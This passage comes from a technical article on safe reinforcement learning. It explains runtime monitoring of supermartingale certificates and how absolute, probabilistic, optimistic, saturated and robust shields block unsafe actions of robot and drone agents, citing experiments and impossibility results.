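With these rules, every ω-regular property that holds almost surely in a system with countably many states has a certificate. If a property holds with a lower probability, some certificate proves a bound as close to that probability as desired. Countable systems include those whose states are whole numbers, but not robots with continuous positions and speeds. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues show that the decomposition also works for continuous states, but a complete rule for proving almost-sure arrival is still missing there. The completeness result applies to systems whose policy is already fixed. It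 guarantees that a certificate exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and automating the search is still an open problem.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

A certificate depends on a model of the environment, so it can become invalid if, for example, a wet floor changes the probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that watches a single run of the deployed system and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the certificate W no longer falls as required. W only has to fall on average, so a single rise is not enough evidence.

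The monitor places imaginary bets against the certificate, starting with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake between 0 and 1 based on the steps so far. After the step, it calculates a score that is positive if W fell by less than required, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. While the certificate is valid, the expected score is never above 0, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

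In the researchers' example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips back by the same distance. The distance to the target is a valid certificate, and it falls by 0.005 per step on average. A forward step scores −0.25 and a slip scores 0.75. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so ten slips in a row would raise an alarm.

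Now suppose part of the route is a hill, where slips are more likely. Any increase in the probability of a slip violates the certificate's condition. But if slips remain less likely than forward steps, the robot still gets closer on average and still arrives. When an alarm occurs, the proof therefore no longer applies, but the property may still hold.

The monitor can also miss real violations. Giacobbe and colleagues tested different ways of choosing the stake on three control systems with altered dynamics. The monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs when it based the stake mainly on scores from nearby states, and in 29.7% when it gave all past scores equal weight. On 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from the work of Badings and colleagues, also with altered dynamics, the figures were 43.1% and 10.7%. The nearby-state method helps because a certificate often fails only in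 one region.

Small violations are hard to distinguish from chance. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller by 5%, its certificate was invalid at every step, but no monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, the monitors detected the violation in every run. Detection can also be slow. In a building whose heating had lost 8% of its power, the best monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, but the median delay was 3,043 observations. The monitors only raise alarms, and connecting them to a system that intervenes is left to future work.

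## How does a shield keep an agent safe at every step?

A shield checks an agent's actions while the agent runs and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a formal requirement, whereas the monitor in the previous section can only raise an alarm. An engineer computes the shield in advance from the requirement and a model of the environment. The policy can be a neural network of any size, because nobody has to prove anything about it.

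### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. One is a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of the safe actions in the current state, and the agent picks one. The learning algorithm has to accept such a list, as the "masked" versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do.

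A post-shield checks each action after the agent chooses it. It passes safe actions on to the environment and replaces unsafe ones with safe alternatives. The agent doesn't need any information about the shield, so a post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

Replacing actions complicates learning. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses "east" near the stairwell and the shield makes it wait instead. The robot receives the reward for waiting, and the learning algorithm needs a value to record for "east". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, consider two options. The algorithm can record a penalty, which discourages the robot from choosing "east" there again. Or it can record the reward for waiting, in which case the robot may keep choosing "east" indefinitely, though this is harmless while the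 shield is on. With either option, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

It is not clear which placement is better for learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a post-shield's corrections can bias what the agent learns. But in the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or moving them to nearby safe ones (projection). Projection often puts the action on the border of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe.

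### A game against the environment

To decide which actions are safe, the engineer treats the environment as an opponent in a safety game. At each step the agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks the worst outcome the model allows. The agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. Its winning region is the set of states from which it can stay out of unsafe states forever.

An algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards:

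1. Start with the set of unsafe states, and call these states dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a response that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The remaining states are the winning region.

Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and cell 5 is the stairwell. The robot can move west, move east or wait. In cells 1 to 3, every action has the intended effect. The floor of cell 4 is wet, so the robot may slide into cell 5 whichever action it takes there, even waiting.

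The algorithm starts with cell 5. It then adds cell 4, because every action there gives the opponent a chance to push the robot into the stairwell. It does not add cell 3, since the robot can wait there or go back to cell 2. Cells 1 and 2 are safe for the same reason, so the algorithm stops. The winning region is cells 1, 2 and 3, and the shield blocks only the move east from cell 3.

A simpler rule that blocked only moves directly into the stairwell would let the robot enter cell 4, where no action is safe. Unlike the Atari shield described earlier, the algorithm avoids this without looking a fixed number of steps ahead.

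The shield's rule applies only to the next step, but following it at every step keeps the robot safe forever. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and no permitted action can lead out of the region. The winning region is therefore an invariant of the shielded system, whichever permitted actions the policy picks. This is a sure guarantee, as defined in the first section, so it depends on which outcomes the model includes but not on their probabilities.

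The shield also blocks only the actions it has to. Any shield that allowed the robot into cell 4 would give the opponent a way to win. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this in general by constructing, for each blocked action, an environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. If the agent took the action in that environment, it would have a positive probability of violating the requirement, whatever it did afterwards.

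The shield restricts the robot "no more than it has to" only relative to the model and to a demand for certainty. Even if the chance of sliding in cell 4 were one in a billion, the shield would keep the robot out, and a packing station there would never receive a delivery. If the robot could slide one cell east from every cell, the algorithm would add cells 3, 2 and 1 in turn and leave no winning region. No shield could then guarantee safety, and the owner would have to accept some risk.

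### Planning further ahead

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the shield has to act several steps before a violation would occur. A water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

If the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, the level can rise to 99 before the valve may close again. If it opens at 94 litres, the level could reach 100. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. It also prevents the valve from closing below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before the valve may open again.

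The rule about the valve concerns a sequence of actions, so the game uses an automaton, as a product MDP does, to record how long the valve has been in its current position. The resulting game has 602 states, and the algorithm computes the shield in less than a second.

The model of the tank contains only what matters for safety. The learning agent's task is to save energy, but the model omits the heater's energy use because the shield does not need it. The algorithm's running time is linear in the size of the game, so leaving out irrelevant details can make the algorithm much faster. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

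If the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the run as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

### Effects on learning speed and reward

Engineers first developed shields for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning and compared agents with and without shields on several tasks.

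| Task | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting regions of a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | Q-learning with a table | 2 seconds | Faster learning, no violations |
| Visiting regions of a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 seconds | No violations, best path found with one version of the shield |
| Driving around a block | Deep Q-learning | 2 seconds | Faster learning, no crashes |
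| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Deep Q-learning | Not reported | Similar scores, no violations |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm | Under 1 second | Optimal policy reached sooner |

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of its training. In the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

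The faster learning in the grids is partly due to agents learning about several actions in one step. An agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. If the list has three actions and all are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield chose instead. In the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path, and the other agents settled on a worse one.

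In *Seaquest*, the network received only screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the emulator. A physical robot would have to get this information from its sensors.

More recent experiments show similar benefits. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and reached a reward similar to the unshielded agent's in a fraction of the time. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary.

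Pranger and Könighofer's main contribution is TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield from a model and a safety property and attaches it to a standard training environment. Users previously had to write this connection themselves. The library still lists every state individually, which limits it to small environments, and for most tasks someone has to write the model.

A shield can also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

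### When does learning still converge?

Alshiekh and colleagues show that algorithms with a convergence proof, such as tabular Q-learning, still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. They converge to the best policy in the shielded environment, but that policy may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

The argument requires that the agent can observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the water valve has been open. Otherwise, the same action in what looks like the same state could have different effects. The argument also requires that a post-shield choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, which may be random as long as the probabilities don't change over time.

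For a simple requirement such as "never enter the stairwell", the shield often needs no memory, so the agent only has to observe the environment. Deep Q-learning has no convergence proof, with or without a shield, but the safety guarantee does not depend on convergence and holds from the first step of training.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

In the corridor, whether the robot is safe depends only on its cell, but for a heavier robot it also depends on speed. Suppose the stairwell is now cell 10 and the robot's speed can change by at most one cell per step. A robot parked in cell 7 is safe, but one that has just moved there from cell 4 has a speed of 3. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two cells to cell 9 and then one more into the stairwell.

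Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields for requirements of this kind. If sₜ is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, the speed is sₜ − sₜ₋₁ and the acceleration is

sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂.

The next derivative, called jerk, measures how abruptly the acceleration changes, and a limit on it can protect passengers from injury.

Checking an acceleration limit requires three consecutive positions, but the shield only has to remember the latest two, because the third is the position the next action would lead to. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative requires a memory of k states. Cano and colleagues prove that a shorter memory is not always enough. In their example, the environment reveals one bit, which the agent has to reproduce k steps later after passing through a corridor of identical cells. A shield with a shorter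 memory has lost the bit by then.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with k, so the researchers also developed a method that solves the limits one at a time. Once it rules out a speed as unsafe near a wall, it skips any accelerations that involve that speed. On one simulated car task with limits up to the fourth derivative, this reduced the computing time from 48 to 19 seconds, while a simpler baseline did not finish within a minute. On a task where the earlier limits ruled nothing out, the method was slightly slower than solving all the limits at once. In simulated drives, cars with higher-order shields tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns.

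### When the agent cannot see its exact state

The shields above work only if the current state is known. Suppose the robot in the original corridor has no position sensor, and its moves in cells 1 to 3 sometimes fail, leaving it in place. It starts in cell 2 and tries to move east, so it is now in cell 2 or cell 3. Another move east would be harmless from cell 2, but from cell 3 it could take the robot into the dangerous cell 4. A shield that guarantees safety must therefore block the move until it can rule out cell 3.

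*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to shield deep reinforcement learning agents. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. It permits an action only if every belief support that could result is also safe. Updating the set requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

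For a safety requirement, the model must include every transition that can happen. It may also include some that cannot, since these only make the shield more cautious. If the shield also has to keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen, because an impossible one could make the goal seem reachable from a state where it is not.

The researchers tested shields on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps with an uncertain starting position. The table shows the average number of episodes with a violation during 5,000 episodes of training with the Reinforce algorithm.

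| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Turned off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was suddenly removed had learned to rely on it. When the shield was removed gradually, it was active at random with a probability that fell over time, so agents sometimes experienced the consequences of unsafe actions. Gradual removal worked far better than sudden removal but did not eliminate violations, so only a shield that stays on provides a guarantee.

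In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. Giving agents the belief support without a shield also helped them learn, though less than a shield did, and it did not keep them safe.

Late observations cause similar uncertainty, because the shield must judge an action without knowing the current state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) extends the safety game to include this delay. A state that is dangerous with a short delay is also dangerous with a longer one, so the algorithm can solve the game for increasing delays and discard dangerous states as it goes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tests of these shields in the driving simulator Carla, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

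### Why safety does not guarantee progress

A robot that waits in cell 3 forever never falls down the stairs, so the shield does not intervene. If the charger is in cell 1, the robot violates GF *charger*, but no single step causes the violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why this makes liveness hard to enforce. Whenever a shield forces the robot towards its charger, it may be intervening too early, because the robot might have gone there by itself a moment later.

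One solution is to assume that the agent is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. The shield blocks only actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as those that would drain a drone's battery before it arrives. Carr and colleagues prove that a fair agent with such a shield reaches its goal with probability 1.

The guarantee covers only fair agents, such as one that gives every permitted action some fixed positive probability. It does not cover a deterministic policy that always waits in cell 3. The guarantee also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach its goal. In one grid task, where the agent has to evade a faster robot, a shielded agent acting at random reached its goal in only 8% of episodes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes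 the same lack of a time limit.

### Enforcing ω-regular requirements at runtime

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a post-shield that can enforce any ω-regular requirement without assuming that the agent is fair. It adjusts the probabilities with which a trained policy chooses its actions. An algorithm first analyses the game and produces a strategy template, which contains three kinds of rule:

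- Unsafe actions: the agent must never take them.
- Co-live actions: the agent may take them only finitely often.
- Live groups: if the agent keeps returning to the states where a group applies, it must keep taking actions from that group.

For GF *charger* in the corridor, moving east from cell 3 is unsafe, and moving west from cell 3 and moving west from cell 2 are two separate live groups. A single group containing both actions would not be enough, because a robot could satisfy it by shuttling between cells 2 and 3, repeatedly moving west from cell 3 without ever reaching cell 1. Co-live actions are not needed here, but they would be for a requirement such as FG *charger*, where the robot must eventually stop leaving the charger.

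At each step the shield gives every action a weight, which is normally the policy's probability of choosing it. Unsafe actions get a weight of 0. For an action in a live group, the shield adds κ × n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. For a co-live action, it subtracts κ times the number of times the agent has taken that action, but the weight never goes below 0. The enforcement parameter κ controls how strongly the shield intervenes.

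The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, sets any probability at or below a small threshold θ to 0, and rescales again.

Suppose the policy in cell 3 waits with probability 0.9 and moves west or east with probability 0.05 each. With κ = 0.1, the probability of moving west after n visits is

(0.05 + 0.1n)/(0.95 + 0.1n).

It starts at about 5% and reaches 54% after ten visits without a move west. With θ = 0.05, the shield blocks waiting after 171 such visits, so the robot is then certain to go west. In practice, the robot leaves within four decisions more than half the time. With κ = 0.01, the limit would be 1,705 visits.

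Anand and colleagues prove that this shield satisfies the requirement from every state in the winning region. The guarantee is sure if the template treats chance as an opponent, and almost sure if it treats chance as random. In both cases, the algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. The time needed to compute the template can grow rapidly as the requirement becomes more complex.

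They also show that the shield need not reduce the reward much. If the requirement is achievable from every state, suitable values of κ and θ keep the discounted return as close as desired to that of the original policy. This works because the shield can change the policy so little at first that the largest changes come later, when discounting gives rewards little weight. For a limit-average reward and a requirement such as GF *charger*, the same is true if the agent can also reach every state from every other. The robot can then visit the charger so rarely that the trips hardly affect the average.

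The researchers point out that in such an environment, a policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability satisfies GF *charger* almost surely even without a shield. But that policy may visit the charger extremely rarely, and a shield lets the owner make the visits more frequent.

The experiments measured this trade-off in 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. The researchers trained each policy to maximise its average reward, then ran it for 100,000 steps with the shield and with a simpler method that only added randomness to its actions. At similar average rewards, shielded robots visited the required region much more often. Raising κ increased visits and lowered the reward, especially when the required region was far from the rewards. The comparison left out the most similar earlier shields because their tools were not accessible.

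An owner can change κ while the robot runs, for example by increasing it when the battery is low. The shield can also take on new requirements during a run, as long as the robot can meet them all together from its current state.

Some liveness requirements are achievable only if the environment cooperates, for instance if people who block a corridor eventually move away. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) deals with cases where such an assumption turns out to be false. The shield detects the violation at runtime and repairs the specification using a program that learns logical rules, weakening the agent's goals only when necessary. In tests on a mine-pump controller and *Seaquest*, agents with this shield earned near-optimal rewards and complied perfectly with the specification. However, if a repair has weakened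 a goal, the agent is complying with a weaker specification than the owner originally set.

### Running the shield only where the policy needs it

A shield that checks every action can take much more computing time than the policy itself. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on Particle World, a simple task where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. They trained more than 250 agents with PPO and selected the best five. None of these agents collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five.

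With a full shield, an episode took between 31 and 40 times as much computing time as without one. Yet the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find the inputs for which the policy is already safe, and turn the shield off there. Their method has five steps:

1. A fast tool divides the possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to estimate which are safe.
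2. A sound and complete verifier checks every region that appears to be safe. If it finds an unsafe decision, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per policy in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.
4. A program can simplify the description of these regions further. The researchers left this step out of their runtime tests because it made the checks slightly slower.
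5. At runtime, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

The method was tested on five policies for each of two tasks. One of the tasks, Mapless Navigation, is a robot task in which the agent has only local sensors.

| Measurement | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with a full shield, relative to no shield | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
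| Computing time with the guided shield, relative to no shield | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the guided shield active | 28.6% to 44.5% | 1.3% to 61.7% |
| Reduction in computing time | 40.7% to 64.8% | 20.5% to 71.1% |

The savings on Mapless Navigation come with a weaker guarantee, because the researchers skipped the formal verification in step 2 to save time and relied on the sampling estimates instead. For Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster.

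The combined system stays safe over a whole run only if the verifier checks the same rule that the shield would enforce. In the corridor, it must prove that the network never moves east from cell 3, not just that it never steps directly into the stairwell. Retraining the policy also means repeating the verification, whereas a full shield would need no changes to work with the new policy.

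## What can a shield promise when some risk is unavoidable or the environment is not fully known?

The absolute shields in the previous section work only if the agent can avoid all risk. Even when a risk-free route exists, such a shield may leave the agent very little choice. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an absolute shield on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, and it allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that disregarded safety. An owner may therefore prefer a shield that tolerates some risk but keeps the overall probability of failure below a limit.

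### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Suppose the robot has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. Over an endless run it is certain to fall eventually, so no shield can limit the probability of ever falling. Over the next 100 steps, however, the lowest achievable risk is about 1%, and a shield can distinguish an action that keeps the risk near 1% from one that raises it to 5%.

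Many probabilistic shields use a finite horizon of h steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing h to match the length of a mission, the life of a battery or the time a safety procedure needs. A short horizon also limits the effect of errors in the model, which accumulate over longer runs.

To compute such a shield, a program finds the lowest probability x_h(s) of failing within h steps from each state s. This is 1 in an unsafe state. In a safe state x₀(s) is 0, and for longer horizons

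x_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x_{h−1}(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows an action if the corresponding sum is at most a threshold ε. If no action qualifies, it falls back on a fixed response, such as braking, or allows only the safest action.

In one demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package between buildings while wind pushed it off course with 5% probability at each step. The horizon was 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With either of the shields that allowed some risk, the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

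The calculation does not include dangers beyond the horizon. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the risks while the agent is on its way to its next decision, which avoids analysing every state in advance. They warn that the agent may still reach a state where every action is risky, and recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between decisions.

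### δ-shields and how permitted risks add up

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold. Their δ-shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state, assuming in both cases that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk,

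where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always qualifies, so the agent is never left without one.

In tests over 300 training episodes with a horizon of 10 steps, this shield raised the share of games won in a small *Pac-Man* maze with one ghost from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the agent's score, but the agent still won no games because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

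A δ-shield does not limit the overall probability of failure, and Jansen and colleagues note that a series of bad choices may still violate the requirement with high probability. Heck and colleagues give an example that is easy to adapt to the warehouse. The robot's route ends at a wet doorway where it has an unavoidable 10% chance of falling. Two aisles come before the doorway, and each has a risk-free path and a shortcut with a 10% chance of a fall.

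In each aisle, the safest choice leads to a total risk of falling of 10%. Taking the shortcut there and being careful afterwards leads to 19%, which is less than twice as much, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. But a robot that takes both shortcuts falls with probability 27.1%. With 20 such aisles, the shield would still allow every shortcut, and a robot that took them all would fall with probability 89%.

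An absolute threshold has the same weakness. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent whose probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1. At each step it can choose a safe action A or a risky action B, and it meets the limit if it uses B at most once. A shield could treat B in three ways:

- Allow B whenever the agent could still meet the limit by choosing A from then on.
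- Allow B only if the agent has not used it before.
- Never allow B.

The article adopts the first rule. It describes the second as too conservative, because it counts past risks even when they caused no failure, and such rules are hard to compute. The third can block every action in other environments, even when safe policies exist. But the first rule permits B again at every step. If B has an 8% chance of failure each time, an agent that always chooses it has a 28% chance of failing within four steps.

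### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and never changes one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every permitted probability of failure above 0 and below 1, there is an environment with only five states where no shield has both properties.

Suppose a lift takes the robot to the left or right wing of the warehouse with equal probability. In each wing, the robot can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a 20% chance of a fall. The owner accepts at most a 10% chance of a fall.

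| Policy | Overall probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| Detour in both wings | 0% |
| Shortcut only in the left wing | 10% |
| Shortcut only in the right wing | 10% |
| Shortcut in both wings | 20% |

Suppose the robot arrives in the left wing and chooses the shortcut. If the shield blocks this, it changes the policy that uses only the left shortcut, even though that policy met the limit. If the shield allows it, it must intervene in the right wing, because the last policy in the table would otherwise break the limit. But then it changes the policy that uses only the right shortcut, which also met the limit. In the original example the risky choices always fail and the limit is 50%, but the argument is the same.

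A shield has difficulty enforcing a limit on the probability of failure because the limit applies to all possible runs together, while the shield's decision can depend only on the run so far. A robot's behaviour in the left wing doesn't show what it would have done in the right wing. An engineer who could analyse the whole policy in advance would know its failure probability, but that means verifying the policy, which shields are supposed to make unnecessary.

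### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has no information about what the policy would have done elsewhere, so it has to rely on an assumption. Heck and colleagues define three kinds of shield, each with a different assumption.

| Shield | Assumption about the other wing | Shortcuts allowed | Does it guarantee the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The robot would have acted as safely as possible | Both | No |
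| Pessimistic | The robot would have taken the greatest possible risk | Neither | Yes |
| Saturated | A fixed rule divides the permitted risk between the wings | For example, only the left one | Yes |

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable probability of failure, multiplied by the probability of the run so far. In the left wing, this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is exactly the owner's limit, so the shield allows the shortcut. The calculation for the right wing is the same.

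This shield never changes a policy that meets the limit. It also ensures that the choices in any single run could have come from some safe policy. That guarantee is weak because any exact run has a tiny probability after many random steps, so new risks along it barely add to the total risk. In a drone task with a limit of 1%, an agent acting at random with an optimistic shield failed in about 78% of runs.

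The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit but blocks any risky choice that might be part of an unsafe policy. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

A saturated shield guarantees that risk stays within the limit, and leaving any additional policy unchanged would break that guarantee. There are usually many such shields. One might allow only the left shortcut, another only the right, and a third each shortcut up to half the time, for a total risk of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 10%. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists whenever some policy meets the limit, but they have no general algorithm for computing one exactly.

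These limits apply to runs of any length, so they can be met only if at least one policy keeps the probability of ever failing within the limit. If no such policy exists, only a finite-horizon guarantee is possible.

### Building a safe shield from past runs

Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield by starting with one that permits only the safest actions and adding choices from recorded runs. For each new choice, a program calculates the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would leave unchanged. It keeps the choice only if this probability is within the limit. In the lift example, it would accept the left shortcut and then reject the right one. The order of the records matters because choices added early can leave too little of the permitted risk for later ones.

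An offline shield uses runs collected in advance. An online shield starts without data and updates after every episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. The same original shield would come to allow the left shortcut in one run and the right shortcut in another. The robot would then take the shortcut in whichever wing it reached, and its overall risk would be 20%.

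The table shows results for agents that ignored safety and maximised only their reward. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here is an additive version, which limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

| Task and limit | Absolute shield | δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.4% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
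| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, almost 100% | 4.7%, 83.9% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, almost 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

In the larger drone task, the δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the others. But it was not guaranteed to stay within the limit, and did exceed it in two of the other tasks. The ratio version behaved like an absolute shield in every task, because each task has a policy with no risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

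The online and offline shields need a lot of data because they treat each history separately. An agent acting at random rarely repeats a history in the first drone task. With a 20% limit in that task, both shields allowed only about 72% of its actions, the same as the absolute shield, while a memoryless version, which considers only the current state, allowed 81%. In most other cases, the versions with memory allowed at least as many actions as the memoryless one. The offline shields used a million recorded steps, although 40,000 were usually enough to nearly match the final result. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, even in an environment with 87,000 states.

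The limit applies to each episode separately. If the owner permits a 10% risk per episode and the robot uses all of it, the chance of at least one fall in 50 episodes is 99.5%. Within a single long run, the recorded histories eventually end, and the shield then permits only the safest actions.

### Planning against the worst plausible probabilities

An absolute shield requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but a shield that permits some risk also requires knowing their probabilities. Treating probabilities estimated from data as exact can be dangerous. If the robot tries a shortcut ten times without falling, the estimated risk is zero, but even with a true risk of 20% per attempt, it would avoid falling in all ten attempts about one time in nine.

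Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a range for each probability. Their method has three steps:

1. A program samples every action in every state in a simulator and calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability.
2. For each state, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of violating the requirement. It assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible while an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.
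3. Each run starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also decides how much budget to assign to each possible next state. Each state must receive at least its upper bound from step 2, and the average budget after the step, under the worst probabilities, must not exceed the present budget.

The requirement can be any safety property in LTL, because the method tracks it with an automaton.

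In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.1. Before the lift moves, it can assign 0.2 to the left wing and 0 to the right, because the average, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, equals the budget. It may then take the left shortcut but not the right one. Reversing the assignment allows only the right shortcut.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' proof that their shield allows every safe policy does not contradict the impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns shields that receive only the agent's choices so far. Here the agent also commits in advance to where it will take its risks, information that was missing in the left wing.

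Uncertainty about the probabilities makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the robot has tried the left shortcut 1,000 times in the simulator and fallen 200 times. A 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 17.6% to 22.6%. The shield uses the upper limit, so with a risk budget of 0.2 it allows the shortcut only about 88% of the time. With more data, the interval narrows and this restriction disappears.

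Every policy that follows the shield's rules provably meets the limit for all probabilities within the intervals (soundness). For every policy that meets the limit throughout the intervals, some permitted policy provably earns almost as much reward (approximate optimality). This optimality is relative to the intervals, so with little data the shield may exclude policies that are safe in the real environment.

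Another theorem bounds the reward lost compared with the best safe policy in the true environment. For undiscounted rewards, this bound depends on the expected time until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe. The general bound on that time grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states in the product and a probability parameter of 0.1, the bound on the time is 100 billion steps. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that the loss disappears with enough data than for estimating its size.

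### What the confidence level covers

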